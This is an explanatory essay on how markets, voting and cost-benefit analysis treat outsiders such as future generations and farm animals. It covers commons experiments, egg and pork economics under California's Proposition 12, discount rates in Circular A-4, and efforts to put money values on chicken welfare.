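Findings like these could depend on design choices, such as whether the experiment used a mouse or a vaccine and whether it ran for one round or ten. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 people, about 400 in each. In one, participants could lie when reporting how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, participants did a dull task, with or without a £10 prize for the best in each group, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

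Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). In a random pair with one person from each condition, the person who had faced competition would behave worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied widely between experimental designs. Seven of the 45 experiments found at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour, two found an improvement, and the rest were unclear. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the average effect. With that much variation, roughly three designs in ten would show competition improving behaviour, even with an unlimited number of participants. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

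Competition is only one feature of a market, and 23 of the designs measured cheating or deception, so the average doesn't directly show how traders treat outsiders. But the average is a good reason not to generalize about markets from the results with mice. Most of the stakes were also small, and someone who keeps 50 pence from a charity might behave better or worse when her job depends on the deal.

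### Passing a pool to the next group

The outsiders in these experiments were alive when the traders made their deals, but *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) described a game in which the outsiders come later. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If they take more, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another follows. A group loses nothing by emptying the pool, and the next group cannot reward it for holding back.

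The researchers started 20 pools, and 18 of the games continued to a second group. Only four of those 18 pools had refilled for the second group, two refilled for the third, and none for the fourth. Yet 68% of participants took no more than their fair share of 10 units. In most groups, a minority of heavy users emptied the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then tried a vote in which each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. If three people propose 10 units and two propose 20, all five get 10 and the pool refills. Without the vote, the same five people would take 70 units and empty it. With voting, all 20 pools survived until the games ended.

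A rough calculation shows how much of this came from the rule itself. Suppose careful people always choose 10 units and everyone else chooses 20. Without a vote, a group saves the pool only if all five members are careful, which happens in about 15% of groups if 68% of people are careful. With a vote, three careful members are enough, and about 81% of groups have at least three. Voting also raised the share of careful people to 88%, which would let about 99% of groups save the pool.

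Hauser and colleagues attributed the extra restraint to people who hold back only if they know others must too. This resembles Sen's isolation paradox, in which people would vote for a law that makes everyone save but won't save alone. A post about the study on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics left open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did.

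Voting has to bind everyone to work well. Far more pools ran out when only three of the five participants had to follow the vote and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on participants' actual choices, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound three people, compared with 84% when it bound all five. Voting also worked less well when groups had to take less to save the pool. Each 10-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take lowered the chance of saving the pool by about 15 percentage points, though the chance stayed well above what it was without a vote.

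Future people could not vote, and they benefited from these votes only because most voters cared about them. A selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool. Evonomics notes that the participants were short-term workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, so the "future generations" were other players of an online game rather than strangers living a century later. Everyone also knew exactly how much they could take before the pool failed. Voters deciding on a fishing quota or a carbon limit may disagree about where the danger begins, and a majority that wants to take more has an incentive to believe that the limit is high.

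### A spokesperson for the future

Another approach gives future people a voice in the discussion. Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and two colleagues tested it in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Groups of three chose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable option that left more for later groups. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to speak for future generations. Those groups chose the sustainable option more often than the others.

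One imagined advocate made a difference, but people who agree to play a role may argue for it because a researcher asked them to. The spokesperson also had to persuade only two others, and the payment at stake was modest. A real council might ignore such a person or appoint someone who already agrees with it.

In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba tried giving future residents a voice outside the laboratory. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. The two sides then negotiated a common plan, and many of its measures came from the groups speaking for 2060. The trial involved few residents, and choosing priorities in a workshop is easier than paying for them. The residents also had to guess what people in 2060 would want, whereas the researchers running the laboratory games had decided what later groups would need and could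 tell whether a choice helped those groups.

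## Production figures, surveys and votes on farm animals

Every week, egg shoppers face a version of the choice that Falk and Szech gave their participants over a mouse, but with far more animals at stake. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses records from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The total rose by about 1.85% in a year when the human population grew by 0.87%.

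Most of these animals were chickens. Sentient Media's *how many animals are killed for food every day* reports that the average person ate 2.86 kg of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kg in 2022. A shift towards chicken raises the number of deaths much faster than the amount of meat. If a steer yields 250 kg of meat and a chicken 2 kg, it takes 125 chickens to replace one steer.

The FAO total also leaves out some deaths, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry (Our World in Data, 2024). It records fish by weight, and a tonne might be 250 salmon of 4 kg each or 10,000 small fish of 100 g, so researchers have to estimate an average size for each species to count the fish. BusinessDay reports that 211 to 339 million farmed fish were killed each day in 2022, or about 77 to 124 billion over the year. The low figure comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group, and the high one from the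 researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke. Even the low figure is close to the number of land animals killed each year.

Leitzel and Shaikh write in *The economic standing of animals* that about 99% of American farmed land animals live in large, crowded units. Green Queen cites a Sentience Institute estimate of 74% worldwide. The global figure is probably less reliable because many countries publish little about how farmers keep their animals.

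### The cheapest dozen eggs

An animal's comfort affects a farm's accounts only if it changes how much the animal produces or what buyers will pay. Suppose a shed costs its owner $60,000 a year however many hens live in it, and each hen costs another $20 a year in feed and care. As the shed fills up, each hen lays fewer eggs.

| Hens in the shed | Dozens of eggs per hen | Total dozens | Total cost | Cost per dozen |
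|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 | $260,000 | $1.04 |
| 15,000 | 24 | 360,000 | $360,000 | $1.00 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 440,000 | $460,000 | $1.05 |

If competition pushes the price down to $1, an owner with 15,000 hens breaks even, while one who keeps only 10,000 to give them more room loses $10,000 a year. The second owner can stay in business only if she accepts a lower income or finds customers who will pay 4 cents more. The first owner stops short of 20,000 hens because crowding would reduce egg production too much. If the hens suffered as much but kept laying, she would have no financial reason to stop there.

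The profit motive sometimes helps animals, because a starving or dead hen earns nothing. Leitzel and Shaikh acknowledge that intensive farms generally protect animals from predators, bad weather, hunger and thirst. But crowding makes animals attack one another, and farms commonly respond by trimming chickens' beaks and docking pigs' tails without anaesthetic, which costs less than giving the animals more space.

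*Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production* (Matthews and Sumner, 2015) compared costs on a farm that ran several kinds of henhouse at one site. Eggs from its aviary, a barn where hens move freely between levels, cost about 36% more than eggs from its conventional cages. The aviary needed more labour and a much larger investment per hen. Costs will differ on other farms, but a gap of that size is hard for an owner to absorb when supermarkets can buy cheaper eggs elsewhere.

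Cost per kilogram also determines how long an animal lives. A farmer gains by feeding a chicken for another week only if the extra meat is worth more than the week's feed and space. American meat chickens usually die at about six weeks, so only about 1.7 billion are alive at any time, although farms slaughter over 9 billion a year.

Breeders have also changed the birds. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, raised three strains of meat chicken on modern feed. Two came from flocks that a university had kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial bird from 2005. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 905 g on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 g and the 2005 birds 4,202 g. The difference came from breeding, since all the birds had the same feed and care. The 2005 birds also needed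 about half as much feed as the 1957 birds for each kilogram they gained.

Fast growth can weaken a bird's legs and bones. Breeders have a reason to correct this when lame birds die or stop gaining weight, but the most profitable bird may still be a less healthy one. Suppose a farmer starts with 1,000 slow-growing chicks, loses 20, and sells the rest at 2 kg each, for a total of 1,960 kg. With a faster-growing strain, she loses 50 but sells the rest at 2.5 kg each, or 2,375 kg in total. She will choose the faster strain unless the extra feed costs more than the extra meat earns.

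### Voting for one egg and buying another

In 2016, nearly 80% of Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power*. Two years later, 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Both laws set minimum space for laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal, and apply to products from other states.

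Yet the US Department of Agriculture estimated that only about 12% of American hens lived outside cages in 2016, and less than a fifth in 2018. Those figures are national, and shoppers in Massachusetts and California may have bought more cage-free eggs than most Americans, but probably not nearly enough to match the votes. The economists Bailey Norwood, Glynn Tonsor and Jayson Lusk described the pattern in the title of a 2019 article, *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*.

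One explanation is that shoppers don't know what they are buying. Leitzel and Shaikh point out that "cage-free" hens may still live in huge, crowded sheds, and that shoppers can usually learn little about welfare from a "free range" label. Shoppers also can't tell how a hen lived by eating her eggs. Information does seem to affect demand. Lusk (2010), in *The Effect of Proposition 2 on the Demand for Eggs in California*, studied shop sales in San Francisco and Oakland around an earlier vote on cages. Demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose with press coverage of the measure, while demand for other eggs fell. But poor information can't explain why someone who understands both labels votes against cages and then buys the cheaper carton.

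Shared responsibility can explain why someone would vote to ban cages but still buy caged eggs. Suppose 10 million shoppers each eat 25 dozen eggs a year, about as many as one hen lays. Cage-free eggs cost 36 cents more a dozen, so switching costs each shopper $9 a year and gets one hen out of a cage. If a shopper values each hen's release at a thousandth of a cent, switching alone isn't worth $9 to her. But a law that makes everyone switch releases 10 million hens, which is worth $100 to her and still costs her only $9. She can sensibly vote for the law and buy caged eggs until it passes. Sen's isolation paradox has the same structure.

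People may also exaggerate how much they care, because they can look generous in a survey without paying anything. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, report that people generally pay less extra for higher-welfare products than the values they give in research, which economists call the citizen-consumer gap. A ballot is better evidence because it is secret and the winners have to live with the result. But a single vote almost never decides a referendum, so a voter can support a ban because it feels right, without thinking much about the price of eggs.

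Part of the gap may come from counting different things. Each adult has one vote, but a large family buys far more eggs than someone living alone, and restaurants and food companies buy eggs but don't vote. The ballot measures also covered pigs and calves, so some supporters may have cared little about hens.

Shared responsibility seems the most convincing of these explanations for people who know what they are buying, because it doesn't require them to be confused or insincere. Even if it is correct, they might not support the law after paying for it. Michigan's ban on selling eggs from caged hens took effect at the end of 2024. The head of the state's poultry association said she hadn't heard citizens object to it, according to Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026). But her members had spent millions of dollars converting their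 barns, so they had good reason to want the ban to stay.

### Prices and pens under Proposition 12

California's Proposition 12 requires at least 24 square feet for each breeding pig and enough room for her to turn around. It covers whole cuts, such as bacon and chops, but not sausages or ground pork. Researchers can therefore compare the prices of covered and uncovered products, and prices in California with those elsewhere.

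*Proposition 12 Pork Retail Price Impacts on California Consumers* (Hawkins, Arita and Meyer, 2024) found from shop sales data that the prices of covered products rose by about 20% on average, and pork loin by about 41%, after California began enforcing the pork rules in 2023. Straight Arrow News reports that the National Pork Producers Council, the industry's main lobby, cites a North Dakota State University study with a similar average. Critics call that figure overstated and point to Department of Agriculture data showing that about 27% of producers already comply without major disruption to the market. Those data show that many farms can meet the standard, but they don't measure retail prices.

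Farmers may receive only a small part of the increase. Moynihan (2026) reports in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’* that Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who supports the California law, gets about 5% more for hogs he sells there. If farmers generally received 5% more, that alone couldn't explain a 20% rise in shop prices, since the hog is only part of the cost of a pork chop. Processors also have to keep compliant meat separate and recover the extra cost from the cuts that the law covers. But Maxwell is only one farmer, and others may need a much higher price to convert.

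In NBC Palm Springs' *California pork law impacts Kentucky farms* (2026), Kentucky farmer Michael Williford said the rule would probably cut his site from 4,800 pigs to about 2,000. If the floor area stays the same, that implies his pigs now have about 10 square feet each. A standard crate for a breeding sow is about 14 square feet, so his estimate of the cut may be too high or may include pigs that the rule doesn't cover. Still, giving each sow more room in the same building spreads the building's cost over fewer animals.

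Proposition 12's effect on egg prices is harder to judge because of bird flu. The average American price had stayed well under $3 a dozen for years but reached $6.22 in March 2025, after the disease killed millions of hens, according to CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*. Three large producers have also agreed to a proposed settlement of claims that they coordinated to raise prices. Earlier California rules, which took effect in 2015, provide clearer evidence. *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare, and Production in California* (Mullally and Lusk, 2018) estimates that those rules raised egg prices by about 22% on average between December 2014 and September 2016, but by only about 9% at the end of that period. Early price rises under Proposition 12 may likewise overstate its lasting cost.

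The share of American hens outside cages reached about 40% by 2024, partly because of state laws. Many supermarkets and restaurant chains had also promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More space does not guarantee better health. The American Veterinary Medical Association opposes Proposition 12 as "not scientifically based" and says it limits vets' ability to suit care to each animal, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026). The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, has asked the association to withdraw its support for overriding the law. Vets may reasonably disagree about the best kind of pen, but a sow that can't turn around is worse off even if she is free of disease.

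### The law in late 2026

According to the pork lobby, Californians eat 13–15% of the pork that Americans consume, but the state's farmers raise less than 0.1% of it. Most of the farms that have to change to comply with California's Proposition 12 are therefore in states whose residents had no vote on it. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 in 2023, but opponents have continued to challenge it in court and in Congress.

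Triumph Foods, a Missouri pork processor, objects to an exception in California's Proposition 12 for meat sold on the premises of federally inspected plants in California. Plants in other states can't use it. *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling* (Neeley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal court dismissed most of the company's claims but let this one continue. A Massachusetts court had already struck down an identical exception in Question 3 while leaving the sales ban in force. If the California court does the same, Triumph could win its argument and the requirement of 24 square feet per sow would remain.

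The federal government has separately sued California over its egg rules, arguing that only federal law can regulate egg quality. Mediaite's *‘Rules the Roost’* reports that a judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the government had not shown that the rules injured it, but allowed it to amend its complaint. On 2 October the court let the challenge continue and allowed California to appeal early on whether the government could sue, according to *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* (Atkins, 2026). Five days later another federal judge dismissed a similar suit against Michigan. Michigan Public reports that the poultry association expects an appeal.

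Congress could override the state laws. In April 2026 the House passed a farm bill with a provision called Save Our Bacon, which would stop states from applying their housing standards to animals raised elsewhere. The Senate Agriculture Committee left the provision out of the version it approved in September. The committee's Republican chairman had said he didn't believe a single Democrat would vote for it, and the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. At the end of November, Moynihan reported that Republicans had less than three weeks to pass a farm bill before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. The two versions still differed on the provision, so Proposition 12 remained in force, but Congress could still override it.

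### Animals that would not otherwise exist

Defenders of farming sometimes argue that it benefits animals by bringing them into existence. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. If everyone stopped eating pork, farmers would breed very few pigs, just as they bred fewer working horses once they had tractors. On this view, a pig with a short but pleasant life has benefited from farming, even though it is slaughtered.

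The campaigner Henry Salt answered in *Logic of the Larder* (1914) that nobody can compare existence with non-existence, because a pig that is never born misses nothing. That is a good reason not to pity unborn pigs, but if it rules out any benefit from being created, it seems to rule out any harm too. Most people would think it wrong to breed an animal whose whole life was pain.

A better reply is that creating someone doesn't give us the right to treat them badly. Parents who neglect a child can't excuse themselves by saying the child would otherwise not exist. Even if a chicken's life is worth living, its owner could often make that life much better for a few cents more per kilogram.

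The defence also depends on how good the animals' lives are. In Norwood and Lusk's *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), Norwood judged that beef cattle and meat chickens probably had lives worth living, while caged hens and breeding sows did not. Others who know farms well may disagree, especially about fast-growing chickens. An egg farmer's costs depend on how many eggs each hen lays, so nothing in the farmer's calculation ensures that the hen's life is worth living.

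Economists who try to put a money value on animals' own welfare also have to decide how to count additional lives. Blackorby and Donaldson (1992), in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*, used a rule under which a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing, u, exceeds a critical level, c. The contribution of all the new lives together is

total value = sum of (u − c)

Suppose 1,000 chickens each have a lifetime wellbeing of 3, on a scale where zero means a life just barely worth living. If c is zero, breeding them adds 3,000 units of value. If c is 5, breeding them subtracts 2,000, even though every chicken has a life worth living. People who agree about the chickens' wellbeing can therefore disagree about whether farmers should breed more.

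## Official appraisals and whose welfare they count

Governments judge many rules and projects by cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money, but only for parties with standing. An official appraising a henhouse rule must therefore decide whether to count the hens' comfort at all, while shoppers and voters can give it any weight they like. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they counted. They described four ways for a party to have standing: it can take part in the decision, analysts can count its preferences if it has meaningful ones, analysts can count its welfare if it can't express preferences, or others whom it did not choose can represent it.

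Unlike adult citizens, hens can't vote or say in a survey what they would pay, so analysts have to estimate their welfare or let somebody speak for them. The same is true of people who will be born in 2130, with the added difficulty that nobody can examine them yet.

### Thieves and foreigners

A hypothetical town can spend $50,000 on street lights to prevent the theft of goods worth $100,000 to their owners and $60,000 to the thieves. If only the owners have standing, the lights bring a net gain of $50,000. If the thieves have standing too, preventing the thefts is worth only $40,000, and the lights bring a net loss of $10,000. Whittington and MacRae listed criminals among the problem cases, along with foreigners, illegal immigrants and fetuses, and did not expect every case to have an answer.

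William Trumbull replied in *Who Has Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (1990) that the method's own principles could settle most of these cases. On his account, analysts ask whether a policy's winners could compensate its losers, and they treat the law as one of the constraints. Nobody owes a thief compensation for losing stolen goods, because he has no right to them. Gayer and Viscusi, in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Benefits*, report that more recent studies instead base standing on a society's ethical consensus, especially as expressed in its legal rights, rather than on the principles of cost-benefit analysis.

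Using the law to decide whose welfare counts resolves the case of the thief, but it also adopts the law's other exclusions. An analyst in Mississippi in 1850 who followed the law would have counted the planters' losses from abolition but not the gains of the people they had enslaved. Animals are property today, so they would have no standing either. Legal rights are therefore poor evidence of whose welfare a government should count, though they may explain whose it does count.

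Dobes's *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis* describes the usual national rule, which is to count the whole of society, or at least its legal citizens, apparently because the benefits should go to the people whose taxes pay for a project. But analysts also count infants, who pay no taxes, and pollution from a power station can harm a foreign family downwind that pays no taxes toward the project.

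Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, proposed that analysts settle three questions before they start: where the boundary of the jurisdiction lies, who within it has standing (undocumented residents, for example), and what kinds of preference count. The doubtful preferences include those for harmfully addictive goods and for public goods that express "moral sentiments". A citizen's sympathy for hens is a moral sentiment, and most appraisals count hens only through such sympathy, so excluding moral sentiments would leave hens out of those appraisals entirely. Boardman and colleagues found that most government agencies offer only permissive or vague guidance, which leaves much to the analyst's judgment.

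### What a later loss is worth today

Future people usually have standing in principle, and the dispute is about how far to mark down their losses. Many economists take the discount rate, r, from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which a gain is discounted merely for coming later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. At 2% growth, people are twice as rich after 35 years, so an extra dollar then counts for half as much, as it would at a discount rate of 2%. In 2003 the British Treasury set δ at 1.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, which gave a discount rate of 3.5%. Its δ was partly an allowance for a possible catastrophe. If consumption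 were shrinking, ηg would be negative, and a later loss could count for more than a present one.

Suppose a flood in 100 years will do $100 billion of damage, and a sea wall that costs $10 billion today would prevent it.

| Discount rate | Value today of preventing the flood | Does the wall pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $13.8 billion | Yes |
| 3% | $5.2 billion | No |
| 7% | $0.12 billion | No |

At 7%, the wall would fail the appraisal even if it cost only $200 million. The choice between these rates affects the result far more than halving or doubling the engineers' estimate of the damage would.

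### The case for discounting and Kysar's objection

The best argument for discounting relies on investment returns rather than anyone's impatience. If the government can earn 3% a year elsewhere, the $10 billion cost of a flood wall would grow to about $192 billion in a century. The people who suffer the flood could then repair all $100 billion of damage and have $92 billion left. The legal scholars Dexter Samida and David Weisbach argued that any moral theory that accepts the Pareto principle must discount, because it would otherwise choose the wall over an investment that could leave everyone better off.

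Kysar (2007), in *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, called this defence more plausible than the others, but objected that it assumes someone will actually pass on the $192 billion. A government that rejects the wall rarely sets money aside for the flood victims, and cost-benefit analysis doesn't require it to. Some economists answer that no special fund is needed because growth will make future people richer anyway. Kysar thought this "trickle forward" defence was "more of a mood than an argument". He wanted national accounts that would show whether the living were leaving enough behind, and a way to transfer more if they were not.

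Samida and Weisbach also suggested that later generations might undo any transfer, whether a fund or a protected forest. Kysar offered the Chicago lakeshore as a counterexample. The city's planners designated it as public ground to remain "forever open, clear, and free" of buildings, and he thought this had changed what the land meant to people and so made it harder to sell off. A fund lacks this protection because the money in it is interchangeable with any other money.

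Kysar's objections to discounting for impatience are stronger still. Shoppers may prefer a dollar today to a dollar next year, but that doesn't justify letting their impatience decide what is left for other people. Analysts also start discounting from the date of the calculation, long before the people affected are born and can feel impatient. The risk of human extinction isn't a general justification for discounting either, because policies chosen by discounting may change that risk.

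Ramsey's growth term is harder to dismiss. As the economist Geoffrey Heal pointed out, it favours the present because later people are likely to be richer, rather than simply because they live later. That seems fair if they are in fact richer, though a flood may hit the poorest of them. Growth can also raise the value analysts place on future lives. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises by 2% a year along with their incomes, and officials discount at 2%, a life saved in 2126 counts for as much as one saved now. Kip Viscusi objected to favouring future lives in this way, and Kysar replied that it follows from the economists' own method.

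The investment argument works for damage that money can repair, if somebody maintains the fund. Norway's oil fund shows that a country can save on this scale, at least for some decades. But a larger fund in 2126 may not be able to restore a drowned city or an extinct species.

### Circular A-4, withdrawn and restored

American agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis. In the 2003 version, the Office told agencies to try both a 7% rate, which represented what private capital earns before tax, and a 3% rate, which represented how savers trade present against later consumption. It also let agencies show results at a lower rate for effects on later generations.

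In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced the 2003 discount rates with a single rate of 2%. According to National Law Review, the method of estimating the rate was almost identical to that of 2003, so the cut came mostly from newer data, after years of low interest rates. The article *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that a "shadow price of capital" replaced the 7% rate. If a rule displaces $100 of private investment that would have produced consumption worth $120, the analyst enters a cost of $120 and discounts all costs and benefits at 2%. The old method discounted later benefits at 7% even when the rule displaced no investment.

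The 2023 version also included default discount rates for the distant future, which fall gradually from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. One reason for a falling rate is uncertainty about the right rate. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, then $100 due in 100 years is worth either $37 or $5.20 today. The average is about $21, equivalent to a rate of 1.6%. Over 300 years the same calculation gives 1.2%, because the 3% case adds almost nothing to the average.

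Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022) observes that cost-benefit analysis in principle ignores who bears the costs, although many environmental harms fall mainly on disadvantaged communities. The 2003 circular asked agencies to describe such effects. The 2023 circular also let them weight each group's dollars by income, and suggested 1.4 for the exponent η. A dollar to someone with half the typical income then counts as 2¹·⁴, or about $2.64. In Railton's example of Smith and Jones, if Smith has the typical income and Jones has half of it, Jones's $60 loss becomes $158 and outweighs Smith's $100 gain.

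Agencies had to use the new version of Circular A-4 for proposed rules from March 2024 and for other final rules from January 2025. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked it and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates the formal withdrawal to February 2025. In April, the budget director, Vought (2025), rescinded the new version of the companion circular on federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* and restored its 1992 text, which set a standard discount rate of 7%. No newer version of A-4 seems to have followed.

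The US National Environmental Policy Act describes each generation as a trustee of the environment for those that follow. Legal Planet argues that too high a discount rate would contradict this duty, but adds that the Supreme Court has held the provision unenforceable. Nobody can therefore sue under it on behalf of future people.

### Climate harm at home and abroad

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and most of the damage from American emissions falls on other countries. In 2010 a US government working group estimated that the US bears between 7% and 23% of the worldwide harm. If a tonne does $100 of harm worldwide, a rule that prevents a tonne of emissions for $40 passes a cost-benefit test that counts harm to everyone, but fails one that counts only harm to Americans, which is at most $23.

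Gayer and Viscusi criticised agencies for counting worldwide benefits, which they saw as a departure from the normal practice of counting only benefits to a country's own people. A government does owe its taxpayers something it doesn't owe to strangers, but even one that cares only about its own citizens may do well to count foreign harm, provided that other governments then do the same. Suppose ten equal countries each suffer $10 of harm from every tonne that anyone emits, and can each avoid emitting a tonne for $40. If each counts only its own $10, none acts. If all ten act, each pays $40 and avoids $100 of harm to itself.

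The 2003 circular tells agencies to focus on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, but that guidance was withdrawn along with the 2023 circular. In May 2025, a White House memo told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it. Under that instruction, most appraisals would leave out the harm greenhouse gases do to Americans as well as to people abroad.

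### Putting a number on a chicken

Most appraisals either ignore animals or count their welfare only as a cost to farmers or as something consumers will pay for. According to Dusel and Wieck, appraisals of animal welfare rules in the European Union and Britain describe the effects on the animals themselves in words or simple quantities, but never in money. Their review of 73 publications sets out what an analyst would have to decide to put a monetary value on those effects.

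An appraiser must choose a concept of welfare. Welfare might consist of pleasure and suffering, of getting what one prefers, or of having certain goods, such as health and freedom of movement, whether or not one wants them. By one estimate, an animal's capacity for welfare is 3 to 10 times smaller if only feelings count than if other goods count too.

Then she must decide how that capacity, the distance between the best and worst an animal can experience, compares with a human's. If a human's capacity is 1, two studies based on neurons in the cortex put a chicken's at about 0.004. Another study, which counted all neurons, got between 0.000003 and 0.017, depending on how it assumed that neurons relate to welfare. The philosopher Bob Fischer instead used a long list of mental abilities and got a median of 0.33, more than 100,000 times the lowest figure. Critics call neuron counts far too simple,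 and a list of abilities may favour humans because humans wrote it. A list that gave more weight to smell, for example, could rank dogs above humans. Dusel and Wieck find the arguments for equal capacity as strong as those for different capacities, and consider the question open.

Adding up welfare across individuals raises further problems. If animals are worse off than people, a rule that gives priority to the worst off would move enormous resources to them. A rule that counts only individuals who will exist whatever the government decides gives no reason to oppose breeding animals for miserable lives. Under the rules researchers have used in calculations so far, a country can raise total welfare just by keeping fewer badly treated animals, and Dusel and Wieck worry that this may distract from treating the rest better. Analysts also disagree about whether to include the pleasure people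 take in knowing that hens are comfortable, since that may count the hens' comfort twice.

The last step is to convert welfare into money. Two of the studies start with the monetary value of a day of healthy human life and reduce it for chickens. A third assumes that a chicken's life is as good as a human life on $1 a day.

| Study | Starting point | Welfare cost per kg of ordinary chicken meat |
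|---|---|---|
| Espinosa and Treich | A healthy human day, at €402 | €17 or €62 |
| Rusman and colleagues | A lost human day, at €291 | €22 |
| Kuruc and McFadden | A human life on $1 a day | €4,107 |

Espinosa and Treich give two figures because they tried two assumptions about how bad a chicken's life must be before it is not worth living. For organic chicken, the same assumptions give costs of about €1 and €60. Switching from ordinary to organic meat is therefore worth about €16 a kilogram on one assumption and less than €2 on the other. If organic chicken costs €5 a kilogram more to produce, whether the switch passes depends entirely on the assumption. These figures are far from usable in a real appraisal.

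Public surveys give little guidance on how official appraisals should weigh animal suffering. In a Swedish survey of 1,072 people, 49% said animal suffering should count equally with human suffering and 44% said it should count less. In an American survey, the average answers implied that one human's suffering equals that of 8,489 to 14,310 farm animals.

### Hens with standing but no money

Leitzel and Shaikh worked out, without numbers, what would happen to farm policy if animals had standing under the usual money test. The test compares what winners would pay for a change with what losers would need to be paid to accept it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an owner could save $10,000 a year by crowding her hens further, but compensating the hens would take $30,000 of better food and care. Giving them more room instead would cost her $10,000 and improve their lives as much as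 $30,000 of food and care would.

| How officials treat the hens | Crowd them further | Give them more room |
|---|---|---|
| No standing | Passes by $10,000 | Fails by $10,000 |
| Standing, but limited by what hens can pay | Fails by $20,000 | Fails by $10,000 |
| Standing, with gains and losses valued alike | Fails by $20,000 | Passes by $20,000 |

Under the money test, standing protects the hens from further harm but doesn't win them any costly improvement, because they have nothing to pay with. Leitzel and Shaikh call this a sort of status quo bias. The same test would have favoured the older farms if officials had applied it before intensive farming spread. The verdict therefore depends on when officials apply the test, which is a serious defect in a test of whether a practice is worthwhile.

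They think this result is the least that standing would do for animals. If officials gave extra weight to gains for the poor, as the 2023 circular allowed for people, hens would benefit more than anyone because they own nothing. Infants can't pay for anything either, but analysts make reasonable guesses about what is good for them.

### Could the winners pay?

Economists usually defend adding up gains and losses in money by saying that, if the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This is the Kaldor–Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. It seems to lose its meaning when the winners are hens or people not yet born, who can't hand over any of their gains.

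The objection is weaker than it looks for future people, because a government could pass the bill to them. It could borrow the $10 billion for the sea wall and keep renewing the loan. At 2% interest, the debt would grow to about $72 billion in a century. The people spared the $100 billion flood could repay it through their taxes and still be $28 billion better off, while the present generation paid nothing. At 3%, the debt would reach $192 billion, and repaying it would cost them more than the flood. Discounting at the government's borrowing rate therefore tests whether the people who benefit from the wall could repay its cost and still be better off. The test is meaningful even though carrying out the payment would require willing lenders and taxpayers for a century.

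A hen can't repay a loan, but people can take something else from her. Dusel and Wieck note that farmers who must provide more space sometimes save on the quality of the feed. This cancels some of the rule's intended benefit. For transfers between animals and people to work in theory, Lusk and Norwood had to assume that an extra dollar adds as much to an animal's welfare as to a person's, although they thought it plausible that $100 would do far more for a pig than for a middle-class human.

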